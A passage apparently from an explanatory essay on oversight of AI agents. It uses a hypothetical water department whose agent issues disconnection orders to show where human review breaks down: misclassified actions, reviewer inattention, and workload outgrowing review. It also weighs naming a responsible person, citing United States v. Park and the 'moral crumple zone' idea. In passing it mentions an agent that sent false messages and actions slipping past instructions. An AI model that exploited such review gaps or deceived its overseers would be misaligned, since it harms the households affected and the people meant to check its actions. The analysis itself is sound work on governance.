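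Approving only the irreversible actions works only if the department sorts the notices correctly. If it wrongly classed five of the 50 disconnections as reminders, nearly twice as many wrongful disconnections would get through. Anthropic's instructions had the same weakness, because submitting a form can seem harmless even when the form goes to a murder inquiry.

The reviewer may also stop paying attention. Ninety-nine of every 100 disconnection orders are correct, so approving them soon becomes a habit. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the department would wrongly cut off a household every four days instead of every 20. Airports test whether staff are paying attention by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. The department could likewise plant false orders in the queue, as long as software stopped any that the reviewer approved.

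If the agent's workload grew tenfold, it would issue 500 disconnection orders a day, but the reviewer could check only 90. The department would have to either hold the rest until they were reviewed, which would slow the agent down, or cut off water on orders that nobody had approved.

### Should a named person answer for unreviewed acts?

Supporters of naming a responsible person can point out that somebody chose to run more actions than people could review, and that this choice could itself be reviewed. If nobody's career depends on that choice, a company may treat compensation as an operating cost and keep the agent running. A named person has a reason to ask for limits, delay a launch or switch the agent off.

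The law already does something like this for companies that sell food. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He was fined only $250. Acme had about 36,000 employees, and Park had left sanitation to subordinates and could not have inspected every warehouse himself. The Court held that his authority to prevent or correct the violation was enough to convict him, though an executive who was powerless to prevent it would have a defence.

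Critics reply that naming a person can protect the organisation more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A company might give the title to a junior employee with no power over the budget or the launch date. South African MPs had a similar worry about the two suspended officials.

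Punishing people for acts they could not have reviewed is also a poor deterrent. A fine works by making people take more care, but someone who has already taken every reasonable precaution can avoid one only by refusing the job, and careful people may be the first to refuse.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the named person has to answer for. *Park* supports holding executives responsible for systems they had the power to change, and Elish's objection is strongest when the person had no such power. Inspectors had also warned Park by letter about another of his warehouses the year before. An executive whose agent had already sent false messages would be in a similar position, but one whose agent failed in a new way on its first day would have a better excuse.

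In the water department, the manager decided to let 950 reminders a day go out almost unread, and it would be reasonable to make the manager justify that decision. The reviewer approved the disconnections one by one, so a rule modelled on court filings would make the reviewer answer for each one. But even a reviewer who meets the expected standard will miss about one wrongful disconnection every 20 working days, or roughly 12 a year. Punishing the reviewer for each miss would be unfair, and the households would still need compensation from the department.
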